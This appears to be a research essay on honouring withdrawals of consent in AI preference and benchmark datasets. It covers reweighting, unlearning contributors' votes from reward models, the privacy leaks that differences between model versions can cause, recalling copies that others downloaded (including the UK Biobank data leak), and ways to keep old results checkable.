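To reweight a dataset, the maintainer has to know which groups have shrunk. The obvious way to find out is to keep the age, gender and ethnicity of everyone who withdraws. However, these people may reasonably object that the laboratory is still using their data, including their ethnicity, which may be among the most sensitive information they gave.

A maintainer can do simple reweighting without the records of people who withdrew. It needs only the original total for each group, such as "200 of 1,000 raters were over 60", which it can save before anyone leaves. The totals should cover combinations of traits. Tazare and colleagues had separate figures for age, sex and region, so they couldn't tell whether, for example, young women in one city had opted out in large numbers.

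The maintainer can't tell from totals whether the people who withdrew had different opinions from similar people who stayed. That would require comparing the two groups' ratings before deleting those of the people who withdrew, and keeping only the result. Even this can expose someone in a small group. If six of 13 multiracial raters called an answer unsafe before a withdrawal and five of 12 do so afterwards, anyone who sees both figures knows that the person who left had called it unsafe. The maintainer could avoid this by combining several months of withdrawals or merging small groups.

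It could also ask people who leave for separate permission to keep a few broad facts about them. That respects their choice, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, as the low response from HUNT's former participants suggests. The Dutch code of conduct for health research, which de Man and colleagues describe, allows researchers to reuse patients' records without consent if asking would produce a selective response that they couldn't correct for. But that exception doesn't cover patients who have objected, which includes anyone who withdraws.

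A maintainer that knows how many raters left, but not what they answered, can still calculate how wrong its result might be. In the opening example, 23.3% of the remaining 900 raters called the answer unsafe. If none of the 100 leavers had agreed with them, the original figure would have been 21%, and if all of them had, it would have been 31%. The true figure was 26%. A ten-point range is too wide to tell two similar chatbots apart, but if only one of the 1,000 raters had left, the range would be a tenth of a point.

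## Whether a contribution can be removed from a trained reward model

If a rater cast 200 of the 50,000 votes used to train a reward model, a laboratory can remove those votes by training a new model on the other 49,800. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" of removal, because votes that were not in the training data cannot have changed the weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that the new model may differ from the old one in ways that have nothing to do with the rater.

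### Training again without the votes

Retraining a large chatbot is usually too expensive to do on request. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) reports that training some modern models takes several weeks and millions of dollars. A reward model costs far less because developers start from an existing language model and only adjust it. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes training one from Llama-3-8B on 15,000 votes with a single graphics card. A laboratory with 50,000 votes could probably afford a similar run every month.

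Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026), in *ERASE*, interviewed team leaders at European companies whose recommendation systems serve millions of people. At these companies, deletion requests take effect only when the company next retrains its model, which happens weekly or monthly.

Retraining the reward model removes the rater's contribution only if the starting model was not trained on it either. If the developers also trained the underlying language model on prompts she wrote, they would have to start from a copy saved before that training.

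Two training runs on identical votes produce different models, for several reasons listed in *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019). The software processes the data in small random batches, in an order that changes from one pass to the next, and parallel processors finish at slightly different times. Each update also depends on all the earlier ones, so small differences grow.

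The new model's scores are also on a different scale. As in Arena's ranking, only the differences between scores matter, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measuring device. If the old model gives two answers 3.1 and 2.1 and the new one gives them 0.4 and −0.6, both make the same prediction because the difference is 1 in each case. The votes don't determine the overall level of the scores, so it can change from one run to the next.

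Scores from the old and new reward models can't be compared directly. If the old model gave one chatbot's answers an average of 3.1 and the new model gives its successor's answers 0.4, the successor may still be better. If the laboratory kept the first chatbot's answers, it can check by scoring both sets with the new model and counting how often each chatbot's answer to the same prompt scores higher. A company that blocks every answer below a certain score would also have to choose a new cut-off.

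### Splitting the votes so that less needs retraining

Bourtoule and colleagues devised a cheaper method that gives the same guarantee as full retraining. Researchers call such methods *exact unlearning*. This one is known as SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. With the laboratory's 50,000 votes, it could work as follows:

1. Divide the votes into 20 equal parts, or shards, of 2,500 votes.
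2. Train a separate reward model on each part, passing no information between them.
3. Within each part, add the votes in ten slices of 250, saving a copy of the weights before each new slice.
4. To score an answer, run all 20 models and average their scores.

When the rater withdraws, the laboratory retrains only the model that used her votes, on the 2,300 others in its part. This takes about 4.6% of the work of retraining on all 49,800. If her votes were in the last slice, the laboratory can return to the copy it saved just before that slice and repeat only the final step. Retraining the whole part would take 5.5 times as much work. If her votes were in the first slice, the saved copies don't help and the laboratory has to retrain the whole part.

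This reduction in retraining depends on keeping each person's votes together. If the laboratory had assigned votes to parts at random, the rater's 200 votes would almost certainly have been spread across all 20 parts, and the laboratory would have to retrain every model. Even the six conversations of a typical PRISM participant would be spread across about five parts on average. *Edge Unlearning is Not "on Edge"!* (2024) describes a system that avoids this by assigning all of a user's data to one part.

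But keeping each rater's votes together means that each model learns from few people. If 250 raters cast 200 votes each and the votes are split into 20 parts, each part contains the votes of only 12 or 13 people. If five of the 250 are over 60, at least 15 of the 20 models learn nothing from that age group.

Bourtoule and colleagues measured the savings on programs that sort records or pictures into categories, using 20 parts and 50 slices.

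| Task | Deletion requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| Varied photographs (ImageNet) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

SISA lost a lot of accuracy on ImageNet because each of its models had too few examples of each of the 1,000 categories. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures reduced the loss to about two percentage points. Reward models also start from a trained model, so they may lose little accuracy too, but no published experiment appears to have tested SISA on preference data.

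The speed-up shrinks as requests accumulate. Bourtoule and colleagues found that splitting the data stops saving time once there are about three requests per part. If 60 raters left between two updates, for example, their votes would typically be in 19 of the 20 parts.

Splitting also adds ongoing work. *SoK* (2026), an overview of unlearning research, notes that using more parts reduces the computation needed for each deletion but leaves more models to train and maintain. Every model also has to score every answer. Reinforcement learning can require scores for a very large number of answers, so running 20 models could easily take more computation than an occasional full retraining. The laboratory also has to choose this design before anyone withdraws, because it can't split up a model that it has already trained on all the votes.

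Scheduled retraining looks like the better choice for most reward models. SISA makes more sense when a laboratory must act on each request within days and training is expensive.

### Adjusting the trained model directly

*Approximate unlearning* changes the weights of the existing model so that it resembles one trained without the withdrawn data. Lubitzsch and colleagues give the usual definition. For any set *T* of possible models,

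P(retrained model is in *T*) ≤ e^ε × P(adjusted model is in *T*) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the removal is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no property of the model can be more than about 10.5% likelier after one procedure than after the other.

Some methods estimate how much the withdrawn data changed the weights and reverse that change. Others add random noise to the weights, or reset some of them to their values before training, and then train briefly on the remaining data. Most methods for large neural networks have no proof that they meet the definition. Bogen and colleagues add that even methods with a proof may lose their guarantee when the proof's mathematical assumptions don't hold in practice.

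Laboratories could also use a simpler reward model, because the proofs of removal are strongest for simple models. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) predicted people's choices with a standard regression that weighted 32 features of the answers, such as whether they use bullet points or refuse a request. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this model averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model built from a language model.

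Movva and colleagues built a simple model to explain what preference datasets contain, and its design would make withdrawal easy. They derived the model's features from the answers alone and used the votes only in the regression, so a laboratory could remove a rater's votes by refitting the regression, almost as easily as it refits a Bradley–Terry ranking. If the rater also wrote the prompts, the laboratory would have to derive the features again. Using this model would mean accepting noticeably worse predictions.

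Few published studies have tried to remove votes from a neural reward model. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did so to improve chatbots. They looked for a chatbot's poor answers, identified the votes most likely to have encouraged each one, and reversed the training steps for those votes in the reward model. They then used the altered reward model to train the chatbot a little more on the prompts it had answered badly, while keeping its other answers close to what they were.

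The chatbots improved after the procedure. One small model, based on opt-1.3B, went from winning 68.3% of comparisons against its version from before reinforcement learning to winning 76.4%. Liu and colleagues also say the procedure uses fewer resources than retraining because it involves only a small part of the data.

This is weak evidence that the method could honour a withdrawal. Liu and colleagues judged success mainly by how often the new answers won, which doesn't show whether the reward model resembled one trained without the votes. They also chose votes that seemed to do harm. They see it as a drawback that full retraining removes a vote's good effects along with its bad ones, but a rater who withdraws wants both removed.

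Reversed training can also go too far. Suppose the reward model gives an 80% chance to a choice the rater made, and a model trained without her would give it 70%. Each reversed step lowers the figure, but nothing in the procedure makes it stop at 70%. If the laboratory continues to 30%, the model has learned the opposite of her preference, and her choice is still influencing it. The laboratory would need to retrain the model without her data to know where to stop, which is the work reversed training was meant to avoid.

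### How anyone could tell that the votes are gone

Nobody can tell from a reward model's weights whether a contribution has been removed. Bourtoule and colleagues explain that two models trained on the same data can have different weights, and that training on different data can produce identical weights.

One common test measures how far the adjusted model's weights or outputs are from those of a model retrained without the contribution. Lubitzsch and colleagues accept a small distance as a sign of success but consider a large one inconclusive, because two properly retrained models may also be far apart. The test is useful for research on unlearning methods, but it requires a retrained model, which a laboratory could use in place of the adjusted one.

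*Membership inference* tests whether an attacker can tell from a model's behaviour that a particular record was in its training data. If the attack succeeds after an attempted removal, the removal has failed, but an unsuccessful attack doesn't prove that the removal worked, because a stronger attack might still succeed.

The attack also has to work before the removal for the test to be informative. *Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection Using Multi-Shard SISA* (2026) reports success rates of about 0.50 both before and after deletion, which is no better than tossing a coin. The attacker couldn't identify the training records to begin with, so the result provides no evidence about whether deletion worked. (SISA's guarantee doesn't depend on this test.)

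A more informative test for a reward model would compare its accuracy on the rater's votes with its accuracy on votes it never trained on, cast by similar people on similar answers. If the model correctly predicts 82% of her votes and 70% of the others, a successful removal should lower the first figure to about 70%. A figure still near 82% would suggest that her votes still influence the model, and one near 40% would suggest that the laboratory had overcorrected. With only 200 votes, the standard error is about three points, so the test would miss a small remaining influence.

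Other raters share many of her preferences, so the 70% is not a failure. Bogen and colleagues give a parallel from image generation. The CommonCanvas model was trained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw him because it learned from people's own photographs. Bogen and colleagues suggest that this kind of inference may be acceptable when someone's complaint is that a company used her data without consent, provided the inference relies on data from people who did consent.

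Removing a contribution is different from *suppression*, which only keeps certain outputs from appearing. Most methods that developers call unlearning in chatbots are suppression. A company could similarly program its reward model to return a neutral score whenever someone submits one of the prompts of a rater who has withdrawn consent, but her votes would still affect the scores of every other answer.

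Approximate methods may also become less reliable with repeated use, so one that passes a test after a single withdrawal may fail after many. Lubitzsch and colleagues tested seven of them on recommendation systems, sending small deletion requests one after another as real users would. Some matched full retraining in some settings, but results varied widely between datasets and types of model. Repeated requests exposed weaknesses in the general-purpose methods, especially on models that use attention, which is central to modern language models.

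The best evidence of removal is a record of how the laboratory trained the model. Mercuri and colleagues propose a certificate that gives an auditor enough information, such as the source code, to repeat the removal. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses cryptography so that a company can prove it carried out the right computation without revealing its data.

A dishonest company might still forge a proof of removal by finding other data that would have changed the weights in the same way. *zkUnlearner* includes a method for detecting such near-duplicates. Near-duplicates may be common in preference data, because two raters who make the same choice between the same two answers produce identical training steps. The company could keep the old model and claim that it had used the other rater's vote twice.

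### Models trained with the old reward model

Replacing the reward model does nothing to a chatbot that the company has already trained against it. Nor can the company simply reverse the training steps for the rater's votes in the chatbot. Liu and colleagues explain that a vote compares two answers, whereas the chatbot produces one answer at a time, so there is no matching step to reverse. That is why they changed the reward model first. (Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the votes directly, in which case reversal is at least possible.)

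To remove the votes from everything that followed, the company would have to rebuild each product in order.

| Product | What the company would redo | What it must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Train it on the remaining votes | A list of which votes came from whom |
| Chatbot | Repeat reinforcement learning with the new reward model | A copy from before reinforcement learning, and the name of the reward model used |
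| Labels written by the chatbot | Label the same answers again | The answers, and the version of the chatbot that labelled them |
| Second reward model | Train it on the new labels | A list of the label files used |

Few developers are likely to have such complete records. Bogen and colleagues note that examples in training datasets are rarely organised by source. Records for the later stages don't need to name anyone, only to identify the exact version of the previous product that each one was built from. But if one of these links is missing, nobody can tell which later products depend on the rater's votes.

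Complete records would show that her votes could have affected a later model, but not how much they did. Suppose the company rebuilds the chatbot without her votes and uses it to relabel 10,000 pairs of answers, and 310 labels change. Two versions rebuilt with her votes might disagree on 300 labels by chance, so the company couldn't tell which of the 310 changes, if any, were due to her.

Anyone who believes that withdrawal should apply to every later model has to justify rebuilding a chatbot at great expense to remove an effect that may be too small to detect. The case for rebuilding is stronger when hundreds of people have withdrawn, or when one person supplied most of the votes on a subject. Using the new reward model only for the next chatbot is cheaper, but it still requires labelling any reused answers again.

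### How much of one person a reward model holds

Min and colleagues estimated the effect of individual votes with *influence functions*, the kind of calculation that Huang and colleagues used to find the decisive votes in Chatbot Arena. They first choose a set of test comparisons. The influence of vote *i* on the model's error there is

influence of vote *i* = −*g*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

where *g* describes how the test error changes as each weight changes, *g*ᵢ describes the same for the error on vote *i*, and *H* describes how sharply the training error curves around the trained weights. A positive result means that the vote makes the model worse on the test comparisons.

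The full calculation is impractical for a large model, so Min and colleagues used an approximation and compressed the figures for each vote from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 votes, the compression took 11.1 hours and the remaining calculation took 92 seconds.

The estimates pick out unusual votes. From a dataset of real judgements about helpfulness, Min and colleagues took the 100 votes that the estimates ranked as most harmful on a test favouring concise answers. Reviewers considered 47 of them mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 votes chosen at random.

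A laboratory could estimate what the rater's withdrawal would change by adding up the influence of her 200 votes. The total would depend on the test the laboratory chose. Min and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't measure the error in their estimates for large language models, because the exact calculation takes too much computation.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) examines many slight variations of a trained reward model to estimate how giving each vote more weight would affect the model's errors. It uses the results to choose new weights for the votes that reduce bias. Even with an estimate for every vote, it changes the model by retraining it on the reweighted votes.

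Movva and colleagues measured what a model can learn about one person. They fitted a general model to data from annotators in the Community Alignment dataset who had rated relatively few conversations. For each of the more active annotators, they then used between one and 16 conversations to estimate a personal weight for one feature, whether an answer uses paragraphs or lists. With 16 conversations, predictions of that person's other choices improved by up to 1.1%.

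Most of what the model needed to predict a person's votes therefore came from other people, although personalising more features might have helped more. But the personal weight can still reveal whether someone prefers lists, as most annotators did, or paragraphs, as Movva and colleagues estimate 18% did. Some other preferences varied with annotators' country, gender or politics, so a larger set of personal weights could reveal quite a lot about a person.

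Personal weights are also the easiest part of a model to delete, because each one belongs to a single person. In this experiment, the general model hadn't used the active annotators' votes, so if one of them withdrew, the researchers could delete her weight and leave everything else unchanged. A reward model that stored as much as possible in personal weights would be easier to correct after a withdrawal, but the company would have to keep a profile of each rater until that rater withdrew.

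Developers can also limit each person's effect in advance through *differential privacy*, which adds noise during training so that no single record can change the model much. Bourtoule and colleagues don't accept this as a substitute for unlearning, because a small effect always remains. Bogen and colleagues report that others consider it enough to protect a person's privacy.

The limit would have to cover all of a rater's votes together. If it applied to each vote separately with an ε of 0.1, the guarantee for 200 votes would have an ε of 20. The probability of some outcomes could then differ by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is too large to protect the rater.

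### What two versions reveal about the person who left

Two published averages can reveal the rating of the person who left, just as before-and-after counts can expose someone in a small group. Suppose 50 people rate an answer from 1 to 5, and the laboratory publishes an average of 3.80. One person withdraws, and the new average is 3.78. The first 50 ratings must add up to 190 and the remaining 49 to 185, so the missing rating was a 5.

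Rounding the averages can prevent this. To one decimal place, both averages are 3.8, so the missing rating could be anything from 1 to 5. With 1,000 raters, two decimal places would usually be safe as well.

Someone with access to both versions of a reward model can make a similar comparison by guessing a prompt and two answers that the rater may have judged, then scoring the answers with each model. If the old model gave one answer an 84% chance of being preferred and the new one gives it 71%, while other predictions have hardly changed, the rater probably chose that answer.

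Full retraining partly hides the votes of a contributor who has withdrawn, because it also shifts many other predictions at random. Her votes are easier to find after an approximate method that changes little besides their effect. A slight version of this risk appeared in the ransomware study, where attacks became modestly more successful after the most extreme deletions.

An attacker may not need the old version. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack on language models that developers have altered to forget certain facts. One unlearning method it examines trains the model to prefer declining questions about those facts. An attacker can look for questions the model systematically declines and so discover what the developers wanted it to forget. A reward model that returned a neutral score for the rater's prompts would expose her in the same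 way.

### Requests that depend on the published model

Mercuri and colleagues point out that many unlearning methods assume people decide to withdraw for reasons unrelated to the model. In practice, someone may be more likely to leave after learning what a model does, as with the rater who objected to the gambling chatbot.

Withdrawals prompted by the published models can undermine even an exact removal method such as SISA. Suppose a laboratory publishes all 20 of its SISA reward models, and readers notice that the seventh strongly favours flattery. Ten of the 12 people whose votes trained it are embarrassed and withdraw. The laboratory then retrains that model on the votes of the remaining two.

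If the ten had never contributed, the laboratory would have divided the other 240 people evenly, with 12 in each part, instead of having one part with only two. Because of this uneven division, the new set of models still carries a trace of the ten who left and differs from what full retraining would normally produce.

Mercuri and colleagues report that Gupta and others adapted SISA in 2021 to handle requests of this kind. A laboratory can also reduce the problem by publishing only the average of the 20 models' scores, which makes it harder for raters to find out what the model trained on their part of the data learned. If the laboratory divides the remaining raters again at each full retraining, any imbalance will last only until the next one.

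## Whether deletion reaches copies, and whether old results can still be checked

After a laboratory deletes the rater's 200 votes and retrains its reward model, other people may still have copies of the dataset they downloaded a year earlier. She would like those copies deleted too. But if every copy is deleted, a researcher who doubts last year's ranking can't check it against the votes behind it.

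When a laboratory asks users to delete their copies of a contributor's votes, the recall can easily fail both the contributor and anyone who wants to check the old ranking. Careful users delete their copies and can no longer check it, while the votes stay with careless users, who are the least likely to protect them.

### What a maintainer can promise

*HABIT* (Song, Jeong et al., 2026) presents 10,563 recordings of robots working beside people who share a table with the robots, hold things for them or point to what they should pick up. Participants may withdraw at any time. If someone had asked before publication, the team would have deleted every video of that person and all data derived from it, including backups. For requests after publication, the team promises to remove the person's recordings within fourteen business days from every copy it controls, including the one on Hugging Face,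 a website where developers share datasets and models. It also promises to leave the recordings out of later releases and stop using them in its own training and evaluation.

The consent form states that the team cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. The dataset's licence, CC BY 4.0, lets anyone share copies if they credit the source. It would therefore still allow a stranger to republish the old version after the team had removed a contributor's data from its own, though data protection law might forbid this.

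Song and colleagues also blurred everyone's face before publication, although the participants had agreed to appear unblurred. The blurring protects people in every copy, including copies the team will never trace. The protection is only partial because people's body shape, clothing and gestures, which the robots learn from, remain visible.

Only about ten people appear in HABIT. If each appears in an equal share of the recordings, one withdrawal would remove more than 1,000 recordings, or about 16 hours of video. If one laboratory downloaded HABIT before the withdrawal and another downloaded it afterward, they could train quite different robots on what they both called the same dataset.

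Sony goes further with its image benchmark, FHIBE, by requiring registered users to delete old versions when told to. But it largely has to take their word that they have.

### Withdrawn face datasets that stayed in use

Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, a very large collection of photographs of people, from its website in June 2019. A group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version, with the faces cropped and aligned, as training data for a conference competition that year, according to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020). The group also supplied models it had trained on those faces.

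Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite the datasets MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC or Labeled Faces in the Wild. They found that people could still get MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC from file-sharing sites and in derived datasets, as *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports. Researchers used withdrawn datasets hundreds of times in papers published months after their withdrawal.

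Derived datasets are especially hard to recall. In Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, Narayanan counts at least 20 that incorporate and extend Labeled Faces in the Wild. A maintainer can tell users to delete a picture by its file name, but the builder of a derived dataset may have cropped the picture and renamed the file. People who downloaded only the derived dataset may never see the request.

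Users also need to know why a dataset was removed. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had retired the website "because the research challenge is over", which gives users no reason to delete their copies. Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023), in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, attribute the removal to a dispute over the rights of the people pictured. They consider continued use of a withdrawn dataset a licence violation, whatever the reason for withdrawal. But they also found that most of the datasets in their preliminary surveys had no licence, so users of those datasets have no licence terms to violate.

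These were takedowns of whole datasets, and some were widely reported. One rater's withdrawal would attract far less attention, so more copies of her votes would probably survive.

Surviving copies can be useful to critics. In the 2020 study of MS-Celeb-1M, researchers examined how being in the training data affects a model's ability to identify a person. They could do this only because the dataset's removal had been incomplete, which left the Imperial College version available. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of a large collection of internet pictures and captions, argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards because it does little to solve the underlying problems. This is a good argument against hiding a flawed dataset from critics, but a weaker one against removing a single contributor's record at her request, since critics can still examine the rest.

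Checking old work with a leftover copy can also be legally risky. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) warns that even downloading some datasets can create legal liability. A researcher who finds the old votes on a file-sharing site may therefore be unable to use them openly to show that a published ranking was wrong.

### UK Biobank's data for sale

UK Biobank has far more control over its data than most benchmark maintainers have over theirs. Since 2024 it has required nearly all new projects to use its online platform, where researchers can analyse participants' records but may not download them. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering participants' data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods.

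UK Biobank found more than 160 listings that mentioned it. Most offered help with analysis or summaries that were already public, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants. One seller claimed to have data on all 500,000 participants. The head of the project behind that listing said a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login. UK Biobank believes the people responsible altered the data before exporting it. UK Biobank's platform let researchers export their results but did not automatically check the files for participants' records. Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

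The coded identifiers in the listings helped UK Biobank trace where the data came from. A screenshot of some of them led it to one hospital's project, although the dataset offered in that listing turned out to have gone to a different project. A benchmark maintainer could number the records differently for each registered user, so that a leaked copy could be traced to the user who received it. This might deter people from sharing copies, but it couldn't recover copies already shared.

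Older downloads are a larger problem for people who withdraw. Before 2024, UK Biobank let about 1,500 institutions download participants' data to their own computers. The institutions had to delete it when their projects ended, but about 700 have not confirmed that they did. The updates that UK Biobank enforces on its platform don't reach these copies, so some may still include data from people who have since withdrawn. The oversight committee that investigated the incident wants UK Biobank to obtain the missing confirmations and audit a selection of them.

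Some copies became public when researchers tried to make their work reproducible. Journals commonly require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers accidentally uploaded participants' data with it to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone could then copy the data without UK Biobank knowing. The committee also sees a reasonable prospect that someone could get a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them, in which case the model would be another copy to trace.

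UK Biobank closed the platform to all researchers on 23 April and stopped analyses in progress. Some researchers reported missed or threatened thesis deadlines. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, announced plans to reopen the platform in phases from September. Under the plan, researchers would at first be unable to download even their results. Later in the year, staff would begin checking a limited number of files by hand, and an automated system would follow by early 2027. Only researchers and institutions that had met their duty to delete data from finished projects would regain access.

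UK Biobank's platform had not reopened by the end of September. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), published on 13 November, an outside security firm had confirmed that the platform was secure, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a meeting on 16 December to hear about the "staged reopening".

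An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considers the move to the platform the most important change, because the old system relied on trust. That is probably right about the 1,500 institutions, which had the data on their own computers. But the people behind at least two of the listings exported data from the platform itself, so it also needed a check on what researchers took out.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that oversight of health data should continue after researchers gain access. For a benchmark with registered users, this could mean asking them every year to confirm which version they hold, and refusing new versions to those who don't answer.

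### Replicating a study with part of its data

Social media researchers have long worked with data that other people can delete. Platforms such as Twitter restricted the republishing of large numbers of posts, so many researchers shared only the posts' ID numbers. Anyone who wanted to repeat a study had to fetch the posts from the platform again. They could not retrieve posts that the writers or the platform had since removed, so they recovered only part of the original dataset, and usually less of it as the years passed.

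With this method, people who fetch the posts after a deletion don't receive the deleted ones, so no one has to send them a recall notice. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* takes a similar approach by directing readers to the official WildChat release for the conversations. But a sound study can appear wrong when someone checks it without the deleted posts.

A hypothetical program that detects abusive posts is tested on 2,000 abusive posts and 8,000 harmless ones. It catches 80% of the abusive posts and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Two years later, half of the abusive posts are gone, many because the platform removed them, but only a tenth of the harmless posts are gone.

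| | Original posts | Posts recovered later |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless posts | 8,000 | 7,200 |
| Abusive posts flagged | 1,600 | 800 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 400 | 360 |
| Share of flagged posts that are abusive | 80% | 69% |

The program hasn't changed, and it still makes errors at the same rate on each type of post. But a researcher who repeats the test will find that only 69% of the flagged posts are abusive, and may conclude that the original team exaggerated. Another researcher who fetches the posts a year later will get a third figure.

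The original team could prevent this confusion by publishing each post's number with the program's decision on it. The later researcher could then select the original decisions on the 8,200 remaining posts. If those also give 69%, the missing posts explain the difference. If they give 80%, either the original decisions or the new ones contain a mistake.

An alignment evaluation could have the same problem if the people who wrote its most dangerous or embarrassing prompts were the most likely to withdraw.

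### What each remedy preserves

Maintainers can delete a contribution and still keep some way to check old results. The main methods preserve different things, and several work best together.

| Remedy | What people can still check | What happens to the withdrawn record |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for citing versions | Which version a study reports using | The maintainer can delete it |
| Cryptographic fingerprints | Whether a copy is the version a study used | The maintainer can delete it |
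| Per-item results without the items | Totals, margins of error and comparisons between models | The maintainer can delete it |
| Controlled platform without downloads | New results, on the data that remains | One deletion removes it for every user |
| Sealed archive | Everything, but only an auditor can do so | It survives in one place |

Citation rules are the remedy that takes the least work. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) proposes that dataset hosting sites keep a permanent page for each dataset, even after its makers withdraw it. The page would include the original description and a standard report explaining why the dataset was withdrawn and what users should do next. A reader who followed a reference in an old paper would then find an explanation instead of a dead link.

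The report should also say what happens to old scores. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) includes invented notices for two versions of SWE-bench, a test of whether models can fix real software faults, though the benchmark flaws they describe are real. One notice says old results are no longer valid for comparison, while the other says to leave the affected tasks out of analyses. Both take effect some months after they are announced. A contributor who withdraws shouldn't have to wait that long, so a maintainer would need to remove her questions first and explain the effect on scores afterwards.

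A version number shows only which data the researchers believe they used. A *cryptographic fingerprint*, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file, and it can confirm which data they used. The widely used method SHA-256 produces a 256-bit code from a file of any size. Changing a single vote changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. If a paper prints the fingerprint of its data, anyone with a copy can calculate the copy's fingerprint and check whether it matches.

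Nobody can rerun an evaluation from a fingerprint, because it doesn't contain the data. If 50,000 people each choose between two answers, there are 2^50,000 possible sets of choices but only 2^256 possible fingerprints. Each fingerprint therefore matches about 2^49,744 sets on average, too many to work out which votes produced it. Once no copies of the data remain, readers can still identify the version a paper used by comparing its fingerprint with the maintainer's list, but they can't refit the ranking.

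Fingerprints can also expose a deleted vote. Suppose a maintainer removes one vote and publishes the other 49,999, and an attacker knows which two answers the missing person compared. The attacker can add each possible choice to the new file, calculate both fingerprints and see which matches the old one. The maintainer can prevent this by putting a different long random number in each version. An attacker without the old file would then have to guess its random number too, but anyone who has the file can still confirm its fingerprint.

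A more elaborate arrangement allows a partial check after a deletion. The maintainer adds a different random number to each vote, calculates a fingerprint of each vote with its number, and publishes a single fingerprint of the whole list of fingerprints. When the rater withdraws, the maintainer deletes her 200 votes and their random numbers but keeps their fingerprints. Anyone can then confirm that the other 49,800 votes are unchanged.

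The remaining votes limit what the old result could have been. Suppose the votes compared two models, and the laboratory reported that A had won 26,000 of 50,000. If A won 25,880 of the remaining votes, it must have won 120 of the 200 missing ones, which is possible. If A won only 25,750, it would have needed 250 more votes, but only 200 are missing, so the published result must be wrong. The check can expose only errors too large for the missing votes to explain.

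Readers can recalculate scores from per-item results, but they can't judge whether a deleted question was ambiguous or whether the marker misread an answer to it. The evaluator also has to remove the models' written answers, because models often repeat part of the question in them.

For a preference dataset, the per-item results are the raters' votes. A laboratory can delete a contributor's prompts, keep only the model names and the winner of each comparison, and still refit a Bradley–Terry ranking exactly. This doesn't help a rater who wants her judgement removed, because the laboratory keeps her votes.

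On a controlled platform, the maintainer can delete a question once and be fairly sure that later users won't see it. An evaluation platform could also be easier to guard than UK Biobank's. Researchers there take away tables and figures they design themselves, and UK Biobank estimates that checking all of these by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. A server that returned only a model's score would leave much less to check.

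This protection has a gap when a company offers a chatbot only through its own service, because the platform has to send the company the test questions, and the company may keep them. A platform also makes every check depend on one organisation. When UK Biobank closed its platform, researchers who relied on it couldn't rerun even analyses unrelated to the stolen data. Once the maintainer has deleted a record from the platform, nobody can repeat an old evaluation exactly unless the maintainer has kept the old version somewhere else.

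Of these remedies, only a sealed archive allows an exact rerun after the public copy is gone. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) describes the two usual ways to handle a dataset that people should no longer use. The Boston house prices dataset, which has a social bias, remains public so that researchers can trace and reproduce old work. The makers of Tiny Images, which had derogatory category names and offensive pictures, removed it from public access. A sealed archive falls between the two, because the public can't see the data but an auditor can use it to investigate a disputed result. A fingerprint published with the original version would let the auditor check that the archived copy was unaltered.

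The contributor gives up the most under this arrangement, because her record still exists. She has to trust that the archive will stay closed, and the laboratory still needs a legal ground for keeping personal data in it. A fixed deletion date, such as five years after the last paper that used the data, would at least limit how long her record is stored.

If she objects even to that, an independent auditor could rerun the main results just before the deletion and publish a signed statement of the findings. HABIT's fourteen business days would probably leave enough time to refit a ranking, though perhaps not to repeat a long training run. The laboratory could then destroy the record. Later readers would know that the published scores followed from the data, but the auditor could no longer test new objections raised after the deletion.
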